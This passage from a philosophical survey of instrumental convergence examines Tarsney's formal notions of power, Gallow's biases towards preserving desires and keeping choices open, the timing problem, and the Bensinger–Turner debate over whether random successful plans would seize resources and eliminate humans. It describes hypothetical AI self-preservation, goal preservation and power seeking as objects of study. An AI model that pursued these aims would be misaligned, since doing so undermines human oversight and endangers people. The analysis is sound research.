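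"Always" means for every pair of trees that the relation ranks and for every distribution that meets the three conditions. So the definition needs no measure over positions, which is an advantage because it isn't clear what such a measure would look like. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires, but none to spread them over all the decisions it might face.

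### Four notions of power

Tarsney takes power to be the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and he makes "wide range" precise in four ways. Here $\pi$ is a permutation of the outcomes, and $\pi(\mathcal{L}(t_j))$ is the option set of $t_j$ with its outcomes relabelled by $\pi$.

| Notion | $t_i$ gives more power than $t_j$ if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ is a proper subset of $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ | strict |
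| Interiority | $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ lies in the interior of $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ | absolute |
| Permuted Inclusion | some $\pi(\mathcal{L}(t_j))$ is a proper subset of $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ | weak |
| Permuted Interiority | some $\pi(\mathcal{L}(t_j))$ lies in the interior of $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ | strict |

**Inclusion.** Suppose $t_j$ offers only a fair coin toss between *a* and *b*, while $t_i$ offers the same toss or *a* for certain. An agent that prefers *a* goes to $t_i$. An agent that prefers *b* would choose the toss in either tree, so it picks a tree at random. If we ignore ties between *a* and *b*, a random agent therefore goes to $t_i$ with probability 3/4.

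The general proof has the same two halves. First, no agent can prefer the smaller option set, because the larger one contains everything in it. Second, some agents must prefer the larger one. If a lottery $l$ lies outside a convex region such as $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$, a straight line (in more dimensions, a hyperplane) separates $l$ from the region. The direction from the region to $l$ corresponds to a utility function for which $l$ is better than everything in $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$. This remains true under small changes to the utility function, so the set of such utility functions has positive volume and, by regularity, positive probability.

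A lottery is in the interior of an option set if the set also contains every lottery close enough to it. Suppose $t_j$ offers only the lottery that gives each of three outcomes probability 1/3, while $t_i$ lets the agent raise any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. Whichever outcome the agent likes best, it can make that outcome more likely in $t_i$ than in $t_j$.

In general, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves on the best lottery in $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. The improved lottery still belongs to $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$, because $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ contains all lotteries close enough to those in $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$. So a random agent chooses $t_i$ with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can increase an agent's power in this sense, if they make it more effective at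 anything it might try.

These two results may look trivial. Gallow says of a similar notion that one can define power so that it is useful by definition, but cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that the results also tell us something about what agents will pay. Suppose an agent can settle for $t_j$ or take a gamble. The gamble leads to $t_i$ with probability $1-p$ and to some worse outcome $o^-$ with probability $p$. The agent prefers the gamble if

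$$p < \frac{u(t_i)-u(t_j)}{u(t_i)-u(o^-)}.$$

Under Interiority, the numerator is positive for every agent that has any preferences, so each will accept some risk to reach $t_i$. Under Inclusion, it is positive for some agents and zero for the rest. How much risk an agent will accept still depends on its goal.

Inclusion and Interiority also cover several familiar candidates for convergent goals, such as survival. If an agent ceases to exist, its only remaining lottery is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, which is a slight idealisation, then survival is better than death by Inclusion, and usually by Interiority too. Similarly, free information never removes a lottery from an agent's option set, because the agent can ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway. Tarsney relates this to Good's theorem that free information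 never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. The case for resources is weaker, since it requires a resource that helps with every possible end.

**Permuted Inclusion.** The main problem with Inclusion and Interiority is that they rarely apply, because most actions rule out some option that another action would have kept. In the left/right example, going right rules out *a*, so neither option set includes the other.

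Permuted Inclusion deals with this by ignoring which outcomes the agent controls. If we swap *a* and *b*, the single corner on the left becomes one end of the edge on the right. Going right therefore gives more power at the first start state, and going left gives more power at the second. This gives "keep more options" a precise definition that is the same at both start states.

Permuted Inclusion is weakly convergent because a symmetric distribution makes an agent as likely to prefer an option set to its relabelled copy as the other way round, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But sometimes the added lotteries don't change any agent's choice. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to *a*, *b* and *c*. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging *a* with *b* turns the upper lottery into one of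 the two lower ones, so going down gives strictly more power. But every agent that prefers *a* to *b* goes up, every agent that prefers *b* to *a* goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

**Permuted Interiority.** Here $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ surrounds a copy of $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ instead of just containing it, which restores strict convergence. Call the copy $C$. Agents that prefer $C$ to $t_j$ are as likely as agents that prefer $t_j$ to $C$, and all of the former prefer $t_i$ to $t_j$ as well. To tip the balance, it is enough to find some agents that prefer $t_j$ to $C$ but still prefer $t_i$ to $t_j$. Take a goal that favours $t_j$ over $C$ and change it gradually into one that favours $C$ over $t_j$. At some point on the way the agent is indifferent between them. There it prefers $t_i$ to both, because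 $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$ has better lotteries just beyond the best one in $C$. A goal slightly to $t_j$'s side of this point is one of those we need, and so are all goals close to it. (If $\mathcal{L}(t_j)$ is already a subset of $\mathcal{L}(t_i)$, the proof for Inclusion applies.)

Convergence isn't absolute in this case. Suppose $t_j$ gives *a* a probability of 60% and *b* and *c* 20% each, while $t_i$ offers only lotteries close to 60% for *b* and 20% each for *a* and *c*. An agent that cares only about *a* will choose $t_j$. Tarsney's own example uses a line segment between two outcomes as an option set. A line segment has no interior among lotteries over four outcomes, so his example would need a looser definition of "interior", but his conclusion is correct.

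For the same reason, Permuted Interiority doesn't apply to the left/right example, where the right-hand option set is an edge of the triangle. But going right is still more likely under every permitted distribution, because each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's unique favourite and two of the three are on the right. So the four notions don't capture every case of strict convergence. Tarsney notes that somewhat more inclusive relations than Permuted Interiority are also strictly convergent.

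### Option sets that cannot be ranked

Tarsney proves that these relations cannot be extended to rank every pair of option sets, so no single number can measure how much power each set gives. His proof compares two trees, described here for three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others.

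| Utilities of the three outcomes | Strike one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 in some order | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 in some order | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please finds two of the outcomes excellent and only wants to avoid the third, so it prefers to strike one out. An agent that is hard to please wants a single outcome and prefers to raise its probability. A distribution that produces only easy-to-please agents isn't regular, but regular distributions can come arbitrarily close to it, and the same is true for hard-to-please agents. A random agent therefore almost certainly chooses the first tree under some permitted distributions and the second under others. Any ranking of the two trees is wrong for some permitted distribution. They aren't equal either, because equality would require both choices to have the same probability under every distribution.

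An even simpler pair is *a* for certain against a fair coin toss between *b* and *c*. If almost all agents are easy to please, about 2/3 of them prefer the certain outcome, because *a* is one of their two good outcomes. If almost all are hard to please, about 1/3 prefer it. This explains why counting options and looking for symmetries failed in earlier sections to compare a sure outcome with a choice between near-identical gambles. No definition can make that comparison without an assumption about goals.

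Tarsney considers a natural numerical measure of power: the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. Striking out scores about 0.69 on this measure and raising about 0.65. Hard-to-please agents will still choose raising, so the measure doesn't predict what a random agent will do. POWER is also a number, but it avoids this problem only because someone has chosen a distribution first.

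The obstacle is that different goals make different kinds of power useful. An agent that assigns half of the outcomes utilities near 0 and the other half utilities near 1 mainly wants to guarantee an outcome from the upper half. An agent that gives nearly every outcome a middling utility wants control over the few exceptions. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles alone must either leave some positions unranked or fail to be convergent. In this framework, therefore, the definition can avoid depending on the agent's position only if it provides no guidance in some positions.

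### Absolute and near-absolute power

How much this matters depends on which positions an agent can reach. An agent with *absolute power* can bring about any outcome with certainty, so its option set is the whole triangle, which contains every other option set. Inclusion and Permuted Inclusion therefore rank absolute power above any position that gives the agent less. Interiority and Permuted Interiority rank it above any position from which the agent can't completely rule out any outcome. The kinds of power don't conflict here, because an agent with absolute power has all of them.

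Nearly absolute power has most of the same advantages. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 98%, with 1% for each of the others. By mixing these lotteries, it can reach every lottery that gives each outcome at least 1%, so its option set fills the triangle except for a thin strip along the edges. By Interiority, every random agent prefers this position to any position where each outcome keeps a probability of more than 1% whatever the agent does. As the 98% rises, the strip shrinks and every random agent prefers the position to more alternatives. Tarsney makes the general point by continuity, since small changes to an option set change its expected utility only slightly.

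Some agents will still refuse to move to the 98% position. An agent that can already have *a* for certain, and likes it almost as much as its favourite outcome, would lose by moving. Others may have to give up too much to get there. So Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from having it and pursuing power rules out, for instance, a quiet private life.

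An agent can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each of them can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power depends at least partly on who can stop whom. Tarsney does not say exactly when this makes disempowering others convergent.

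### Three biases of an agent with random desires

Gallow asks a similar question with different assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a function $D$ that assigns a real number to each way the world could be (each "world"). Her expected utility for an act $A$ weights each $D(W)$ by $P_A(W)$, the probability of world $W$ on the supposition that she performs $A$. He calls Sia's desires *sampled randomly* if our expectation of $D(W)$ is the same number $\mu$ for every world, values above $\mu$ are as likely as values equally far below it, and the values at different worlds are independent.

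Sia is therefore as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$ in any one-off decision. If we reverse her desires, so that a world she valued at $\mu + x$ is now valued at $\mu - x$, her preference between any two acts also reverses, and the reversed desires are just as likely as the originals. The reversal also turns an easy-to-please agent into a hard-to-please one. Gallow's assumptions make these two agents equally likely, so Sia is as likely to prefer a sure outcome to a coin toss as the reverse. Tarsney's weaker assumptions leave open whether she is.

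But two acts with equal chances against each other can have unequal chances in a larger menu, and this is where Gallow finds his first bias, **towards acts that leave less to chance**. Assume that the values $D(W)$ all follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected utility of $A$ is then also normally distributed around $\mu$, with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

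The square root is 1 if $A$ leads to one world for certain, and it gets smaller as $A$ spreads its probability over more worlds, because high and low values then tend to cancel out. Among three or more acts, an act with a larger square root is more likely to come first and also more likely to come last. For example, suppose one act leads to a certain world and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two worlds of its own. Sia chooses the certain act with a probability of about 37% and each coin toss with about 32%. Gallow also proves that with $n$ acts available, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts.

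The argument requires that different acts in a decision never lead to the same world. Gallow calls decisions that meet this condition "grand world" decisions. He thinks they are the right ones to consider, because a real agent can care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of $\pi$ might prefer not to take time off to seize resources.

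The second bias is **towards preserving desires**. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change to new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she changes, she ends up in the world where she has changed and gets *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she prefers of two other worlds, one where she has kept them and gets *a* and one where she has kept them and gets *b*. So she keeps her desires if

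$$\max\{D(W_{\text{keep},a}),\,D(W_{\text{keep},b})\} > D(W_{\text{change},a}).$$

With three independent draws from the same distribution, this has probability 2/3. The case has the same structure as the left/right example, with "keep" in place of "right". An agent that changes its desires leaves its later choice to a future self who may choose differently. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. In one exception, Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the right-hand button would make her want to press the left-hand one, and pressing the left-hand button would make her want to press the right-hand one. Constantly changing her desires can then be the best way to satisfy her current desires.

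The third bias is **towards keeping later choices**. Suppose that each day someone offers Sia a different prize, and she can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Philosophers disagree about how she should plan. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. All but one of the plans begin by waiting, so she will probably wait. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what she would do later, then compares the first prize with the best of those she could still get. One prize is unlikely to beat all the others, so she will probably wait too. With ten equally uncertain prizes, the probability of waiting on the first day is 9/10.

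Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't be sure what she will choose once she is cleverer. Keeping choices open can also mean risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most plans begin with roulette, so a resolute Sia with normally sampled desires will probably play it.

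This doesn't contradict Tarsney's claim about survival. He compares being dead with being alive and still able to act, and a living agent has at least as many options. In the roulette game, the safe option keeps Sia alive but takes away her further choices, so neither option set includes the other. The disagreement is about which comparison is typical of real decisions, and neither set of theorems can settle that. A critic complained that Gallow's models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, and Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every model rather than a particular one.

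### The timing problem

Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it doesn't belong there. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that gives up its goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

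In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is not irrational about means at any time.

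Southan claims only that means-rationality doesn't *forbid* an agent from abandoning its goals. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, he accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational, and that an artificial agent might keep its goals for other reasons.

The replies so far seem to have appeared in online discussion rather than in journals. The most direct is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the "delay objection". They answer that when an agent fails to achieve a goal by abandoning it, the failure can come only after the agent no longer has the goal. The critic responds that means-rationality is about taking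 necessary means, and that an agent can fail to take them long before it fails to achieve the goal.

Other commenters put the dispute in terms of what the agent maximises. Let $V_t$ be the agent's values at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world then. An agent that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right]$$

judges the whole future by the values it has now, and it has a reason to protect them. An agent that maximises

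$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

judges each moment by the values it will have then, and it has a reason to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. Southan denies that his argument assumes either formula. On his view an agent can look ahead with its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens. On that way of counting, Marian has no failures whether she presses the button or not. But if she counted successes as well, pressing would win by one to nil.

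For agents of the kind Tarsney and Gallow describe, the critics are right. Such an agent ranks all outcomes by its present utility function, including those in which it has changed its mind, and Marian ranks a blue wall higher. But the timing problem shows that this is an extra assumption, which the bare idea of taking means to one's ends may not include. Southan agrees with one commenter that the disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal rather than about timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a suggestion that would help the critics, namely that having a desire or an intention partly consists in some tendency towards instrumental rationality. On that view, someone who is content to let a goal lapse for no reason never fully had it.

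### What the definitions still hold fixed

Tarsney's definitions don't depend on an agent's position. They also depend less than POWER does on a measure over goals, since they require only symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity. They still depend on three other things.

The most serious dependence is on the set of outcomes, which Tarsney fixes before he considers any trees. If outcomes record which act the agent chose, as in Gallow's grand world decisions, then two branches of a choice never share an outcome, so neither option set can include the other. Every lottery in one set also gives zero probability to the outcomes on the other branch, so each set lies on the boundary of the space of lotteries and has no interior. Of the four notions of power, only Permuted Inclusion can still rank the branches, and it is only weakly convergent. The argument that uses Inclusion to show that survival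 is better than death also fails, because "alive and doing nothing" is no longer the same outcome as "dead".

The question of where to draw the agent's boundary also remains, and desire preservation depends on the answer. Gallow's Sia counts the choices she will make with her present desires as her own, and treats the choices she would make with new desires as facts about where a branch leads. Tarsney avoids the question by assuming that the agent is certain its utilities won't change.

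The final assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so. He also considers agents that are intrinsically averse to seeking power. If such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. Weak and strict convergence may still hold, because someone who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

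Even among maximisers, the details of the decision theory can matter. In a puzzle from Gallow, Sia wants only paperclips. A reliable predictor has given her 100 of them if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and none otherwise. Before that choice, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what it predicted. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory, which tells her to choose the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, she won't hand one back, because that would gain her nothing. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she expects to end up with none. If she doesn't know, she will hand one back, because doing so is a sign that she received the 100. A sophisticated Sia, who anticipates her own later choices, therefore gives up the 90 and expects to finish with 9. Since she gives up paperclips to avoid free information, the argument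 that free information is always worth having doesn't hold for every kind of rational agent.

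## Convergence as a property of successful plans

The theorems so far assume that agents choose in a particular way. Tarsney's and Gallow's agents maximise expected utility, and even the wider class of rules that Turner and Tadepalli study must respond to its parameter in the right way. Some writers on AI risk think that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on how agents choose. If nearly every plan for doing something extremely difficult includes gathering resources, that would be true before anyone picked a plan, and whoever carried it out. A plan is also just text, which doesn't seem to have a position, so this view might remove the dependence on position without Tarsney's formal framework.

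### Recognising a strategy without knowing the goal

A mild form of the idea appears in an example in Arbital's article, where explorers land on a distant planet and find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether its builders wanted cars or computers, but they conclude that somebody built it for a purpose, because an efficient way of moving energy would help with a very wide range of purposes.

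In symbols, let $X$ be the strategy of moving energy through such cables, and let $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ be the goals that the builders might have had. If there were builders, the probability that they used cables is

$$P(X) = \sum_k P(Y_k)\,P(X \mid Y_k).$$

If every goal on the list makes $X$ at least 90% likely, then $P(X)$ is at least 90%, whatever weights the explorers give to the goals. They can compare this with the tiny probability that geology would produce the same cables. If only some of the goals make $X$ likely, the answer depends on the weights again.

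The same reasoning works for prediction. Someone who plays chess worse than a program can't foresee its exact moves, nor could they foresee a superintelligent agent's exact actions in the real world. But Arbital describes a hypothetical game that opens with a choice between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources later". An observer who couldn't follow the rest of the game could still make a good guess at the first move.

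Arbital also partly separates convergence from the agent's motives. An agent needs no separate drive to follow a convergent strategy, as in Bostrom's example of filing taxes. A strong chess program often protects its pawns without any special tendency to do so, and it will sacrifice one when that gives it the best chance of checkmate.

The semi-formal version of the account still needs an agent, though. It considers the utility functions that can be written as programs of between 20 and 1,000 bits, except those that would need an unrealistic amount of computing. $X$ is convergent if at least 90% of these functions, a threshold which Arbital describes as arbitrary, seem to have their best findable policies inside $X$. "Most" here means most goals, and only the best policy for each goal counts. One can therefore refute a claim of convergence by finding a better policy, as with the overpriced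 plane ticket to San Francisco. By the same test, respecting people's property isn't convergent if a system that wants only paperclips could make $10^{55}$ of them by ignoring property rights and has no apparent way to make as many otherwise.

### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, goes further and attributes the danger to plans rather than agents. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he calls it a misconception that the danger comes from "something murky" about agents or self-awareness. He uses "plan" to mean a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written outputs, that pushes the world into some state that is hard to reach.

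Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that one could write in some existing formal language, where each plan has a weight that depends on its length. We know only that carrying out the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a simulation of a complete human brain on a computer). He claims that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone.

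The usual way to weight plans by length gives a plan $p$ of $|p|$ bits the weight $2^{-|p|}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If $G$ is the set of plans that achieve the goal and $H$ is the set of plans that kill everyone, the claim is that

$$P(H \mid G) = \frac{\sum_{p \in G \cap H} 2^{-|p|}}{\sum_{p \in G} 2^{-|p|}}$$

is close to 1. Bensinger gives three reasons. Succeeding at something so hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is likelier to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and eliminate threats. And human beings are both, since our bodies and what we need to live are usable matter, and we might build a rival system.

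In a group discussion that Turner later quoted, Zack Davis called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology".

This position is strong because it doesn't depend on who wrote the plan, or on whether the writer had one utility function, several, or none. A machine without desires and a well-meaning engineer would do the same damage by following it. So the possibility that artificial systems lack a wish to survive is not an objection. Thorstad's bank robbery example isn't one either. An agent may decline a useful means because it cares about something else, but in this thought experiment somebody has already pressed the button. One commenter in the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defends Bensinger's emphasis on these grounds, saying that convergence is a property of "problem-space rather than of agency" and that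 newcomers often miss this.

Bensinger doesn't give enough support for moving from "useful" to "most plans". Adding a step that gathers resources makes a plan longer, so it is less likely to be drawn. Another commenter in that discussion doubts that lethal plans would dominate if we condition only on success. The commenter guesses that the missing reasoning may be that lethal plans are more likely to succeed, so more small variations on them also succeed. A plan that begins by taking control of everything might survive many changes to its later details, while a delicate plan might fail if anything changed. That could be right, but it depends on how many variants there are, which Bensinger doesn't estimate.

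He also doesn't claim that every successful plan is dangerous, and he allows that one might build machinery that picks from a narrower, much safer set of plans that still work. In a footnote, he grants that random plans are not a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. His point is that human plans are a misleading guide, because people share so much psychology.

### Turner's reply

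Turner answers Davis and Bensinger in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, first arguing that they use the wrong name for their claim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. Davis and Bensinger claim that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*.

Most successful plans can be dangerous without maximisers choosing dangerous ones, and vice versa. Suppose that each of many goals has 100 plans that would achieve it, and that one works best. If only the best plan for each goal is dangerous, every maximiser will do something dangerous, even though 99% of the successful plans are safe. If only the best plan is safe, no maximiser will do anything dangerous, even though 99% of the successful plans are.

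Turner then argues that both kinds of convergence depend on "AI psychology", by which he means anything that affects how a system works out what to do next. Instrumental convergence depends on it because his theorems require an assumption, such as retargetability, about how a system turns a goal into a choice. The dependence is less obvious for success-conditioned convergence.

He imagines standing in a long corridor with a one-way door at each end. One leads to apples and the other to bananas, and he has only a few minutes. He can't eat both, whatever his psychology. Reality determines which results are possible and what he must give up for each, but not which door he takes.

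For an AI, the place of that choice is taken by a function $f$ that selects a plan from the set of possible plans. Turner thinks that people who find the danger "in the task itself" tacitly assume the function

$$f_{\text{pure-success}}(\text{Plans}) = \underset{p \,\in\, \text{Plans}}{\arg\max}\ \text{SuccessProbability}(p).$$

He compares it with a function that has a correct safety constraint. The constrained function never selects a dangerous plan, but it may succeed less often. The difference between the two probabilities of success is the *alignment tax*. The size of the tax depends on the world, but the system determines whether the lower probability of success is accepted.

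At one extreme, no safe plan can accomplish the task. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, and he agrees that the danger there comes from the task itself. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find, and any danger comes from how the system selects among plans. He takes Bensinger and Davis to mean cases in between, where both the task and the selection process matter.

The random draw is supposed to avoid all this, because it doesn't mention a selector. Turner replies that drawing plans by length and throwing away the failures *is* a way of selecting plans. A system with a strong aversion to lying would choose different plans from one that hated people, and a length-weighted draw doesn't describe how either would choose. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe. He accepts that someone might defend a weaker conjecture that, by default, optimising hard for success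 produces systems that select dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are unsafe.

The function Turner attributes to his opponents picks the plan with the highest chance of success, regardless of how long the plans are or how many there are of each kind. Both matter a great deal in Bensinger's draw, so this detail of the reply doesn't match the view it answers.

### One harmful plan and 512 safe ones

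Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. Exactly 513 plans achieve some goal, and all of them are certain to work. One is harmful and takes 10 bits to write down. The other 512 are safe and take 20 bits each. The harmful plan has a weight of $2^{-10}$, and the safe plans together have a weight of $512 \times 2^{-20} = 2^{-11}$. A random successful plan is therefore harmful with probability

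$$\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-10} + 2^{-11}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Now write the same plans in a second language, which lacks a short word for something that the harmful plan uses. The harmful plan takes 12 bits in this language, and the safe ones still take 20. The probability becomes

$$\frac{2^{-12}}{2^{-12} + 2^{-11}} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

| Way of selecting one of the 513 plans | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
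| At random by length, first language | 2/3 |
| At random by length, second language | 1/3 |
| At random with equal weights | 1/513 |
| From the safe plans only | 0 |

The plans and their effects are the same in every row. If we also assume that the harmful plan succeeds 99% of the time and each safe plan 98% of the time, Turner's pure-success function always selects the harmful plan, in either language and with any number of safe plans. The constrained function avoids the harmful plan, which lowers the success rate by one percentage point (the alignment tax).

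So Turner is right that what most plans would do depends on how we weight the plans, as well as on what each plan would do. But the example doesn't support his further claim that the weights are a *psychological* assumption. The two languages are not the minds of two agents, and we can calculate both figures without assuming anyone will ever select plans by length. The weights become an assumption about a system only when someone uses the result to predict its behavior.

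Bensinger has a possible defence, because he makes his claim for *any* existing formal language. If harmful plans outweighed safe ones by $2^{100}$ to 1, they would still be far ahead in a language that made every harmful plan 50 bits longer. In the example, harmful plans are ahead by only 2 to 1, a margin of one bit, so a change of two bits reverses the order. His conclusion could still hold in a different language if the margin is large enough, but he gives no argument about its size.

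### Whether typical plans explain actual ones

A commenter on Turner's post offered an analogy from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, and somebody is about to close it. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door quickly enough to let them pass in only one direction. Still, "very few arrangements have more than 55% of the particles on one side" is a good first explanation of why this person won't trap more than 55% of them on one side. The commenter suggests that "most programs that lead to a mind-upload device also kill humanity" may likewise be a good first explanation of why an actual attempt would end badly. The commenter doesn't claim to know that it is, but argues that Turner hasn't refuted it by noting that a different distribution is possible.

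Turner replied that the blame still belongs to our way of generating distributions over programs, not to the space of programs itself. The commenter partly agreed, but thought it fair to blame the space of arrangements in the gas example, where a uniform weighting is implicitly assumed.

I think the commenter is right about the gas, and that an explanation can be good without stating its weighting. But this one is good because of two facts about gases. First, the margin is so large that moderately wrong weights make no difference. With only 10,000 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55% on a given side is below one in $10^{22}$. Second, a person closing a door doesn't respond to where the particles are. People who build AI systems, however, may respond to whether plans are harmful, for instance by testing a system and changing it when it proposes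 something dangerous, which would correspond to tracking the particles. The two sides disagree about how well this works, and neither the length-weighted draw nor Turner's reply to it settles that.

Some of the dispute is about wording. Another commenter observed that Turner's "psychology" amounts to a prior over policies (the probabilities of the policies a system might follow) and has little to do with how the system makes decisions. On that reading, his title means that nothing holds for most plans until one assigns weights to them. Davis could accept this and still say that what each plan would do is a fact about reality.

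The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already raised a similar problem in 2023, in the comments on Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He asked which distribution a "random plan" comes from, and why the lengths of plans in a formal language should describe neural network training, or describe it any better than they describe human learning. A commenter called dxu replied that it is enough for a machine's tendencies to differ from ours, since an arbitrary set of tendencies is unlikely to produce the kinds of plans people make. Pope answered that people's tendencies also differ from one another without making their values alien to each other, and that training on human data makes networks somewhat more like us.

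A third participant suggested that Bensinger instead argue that human plans come from a distribution with peculiar features, due to our biology and culture, and that large neural networks will lack those features. This version is easier to defend, but it compares two kinds of planner, so it no longer treats convergence as a property of the plans alone. Richard Ngo objected to Bensinger's framing more directly. He worries about agents that try to achieve goals, and he thought it plainly false to call that worry a misconception.

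### Whether a plan has a position

Even with agreed weights, the set of successful plans depends on the starting point. In the left/right example, the plan "go right, then choose *b*" leads to *b* from the first start state. From the second, where the junction is to the left, going right under the same plan leads to *a*, and the second instruction has no effect.

Whether a plan works also depends on who carries it out. "Write to the laboratory and tell the staff to begin" may work if the director does it and fail if a stranger does. So $G$, the set of plans that achieve the goal, should be $G(s,e)$, where $s$ is the starting state and $e$ is the person or system that executes the plan. The probability of harm can also depend on both. In Turner's divided universe, for example, a plan that would kill everyone if an AI executed it on our side would not affect us if the AI executed it on the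 other side.

Bensinger's restriction to hard goals hides some of this dependence on the starting position. How hard a goal is to reach depends on where the plan starts, so a claim about plans for hard goals already refers to a starting position. Whole-brain emulation is hard to reach from where we are now, but if someone had already worked out how to do it and left us the design, a short and harmless plan would begin with retrieving that design.

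Arbital's definition is more explicit about the agent's situation. In its formulas, an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility given its situation, and the claim of convergence covers many goals and many situations. A special case in which gathering resources backfires doesn't refute the claim, because the claim concerns the circumstances we think most probable in our universe. This amounts to an informal average over situations, weighted by our beliefs about the world.

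One could try to make the plans position-independent by adding conditions. "Go to whichever side has the junction, then choose *b*" works from both start states. A plan for inventing brain emulation from almost any starting point would need many more conditions. It could list a response to every circumstance, which would make it extremely long, or include a general method for examining the surroundings, doing research and choosing what to do next. Weighting by length probably favours the general method. But instructions for observing the world, modelling it and selecting actions that lead to a goal describe an agent. Bensinger might be content with that, since he says AI developers are building "powerful general search processes". The search inside the plan will still find several ways of reaching the goal, and the one it takes depends on how it selects, so Turner's question about the AI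 applies to the plan as well.

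## Convergence as a property of resources and the structure of the world

Weights over plans depend on the language used to write the plans, but some means appear in almost every kind of plan. Energy, for example, helps to build both hospitals and bombs. This looks like a fact about energy rather than about planners, so it might be better to start the definition from the world. One could first specify what makes something a resource, then define convergent instrumental goals as getting and keeping resources.

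### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to check Omohundro's claim that agents will gather resources whatever they want. Their universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent chooses one action per region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent also holds a set of resources. It divides as many of them as it likes among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. If $R^t_i$ is the set it sends to region $i$ at time $t$, and $T^R_i$ gives what comes back after action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, then its resources at the next step are

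$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R^t_i\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T^R_i(R^t_i, a_i, s_i).$$

The first part is whatever the agent held back. Since it can always hold things back, having more resources never makes it worse off.

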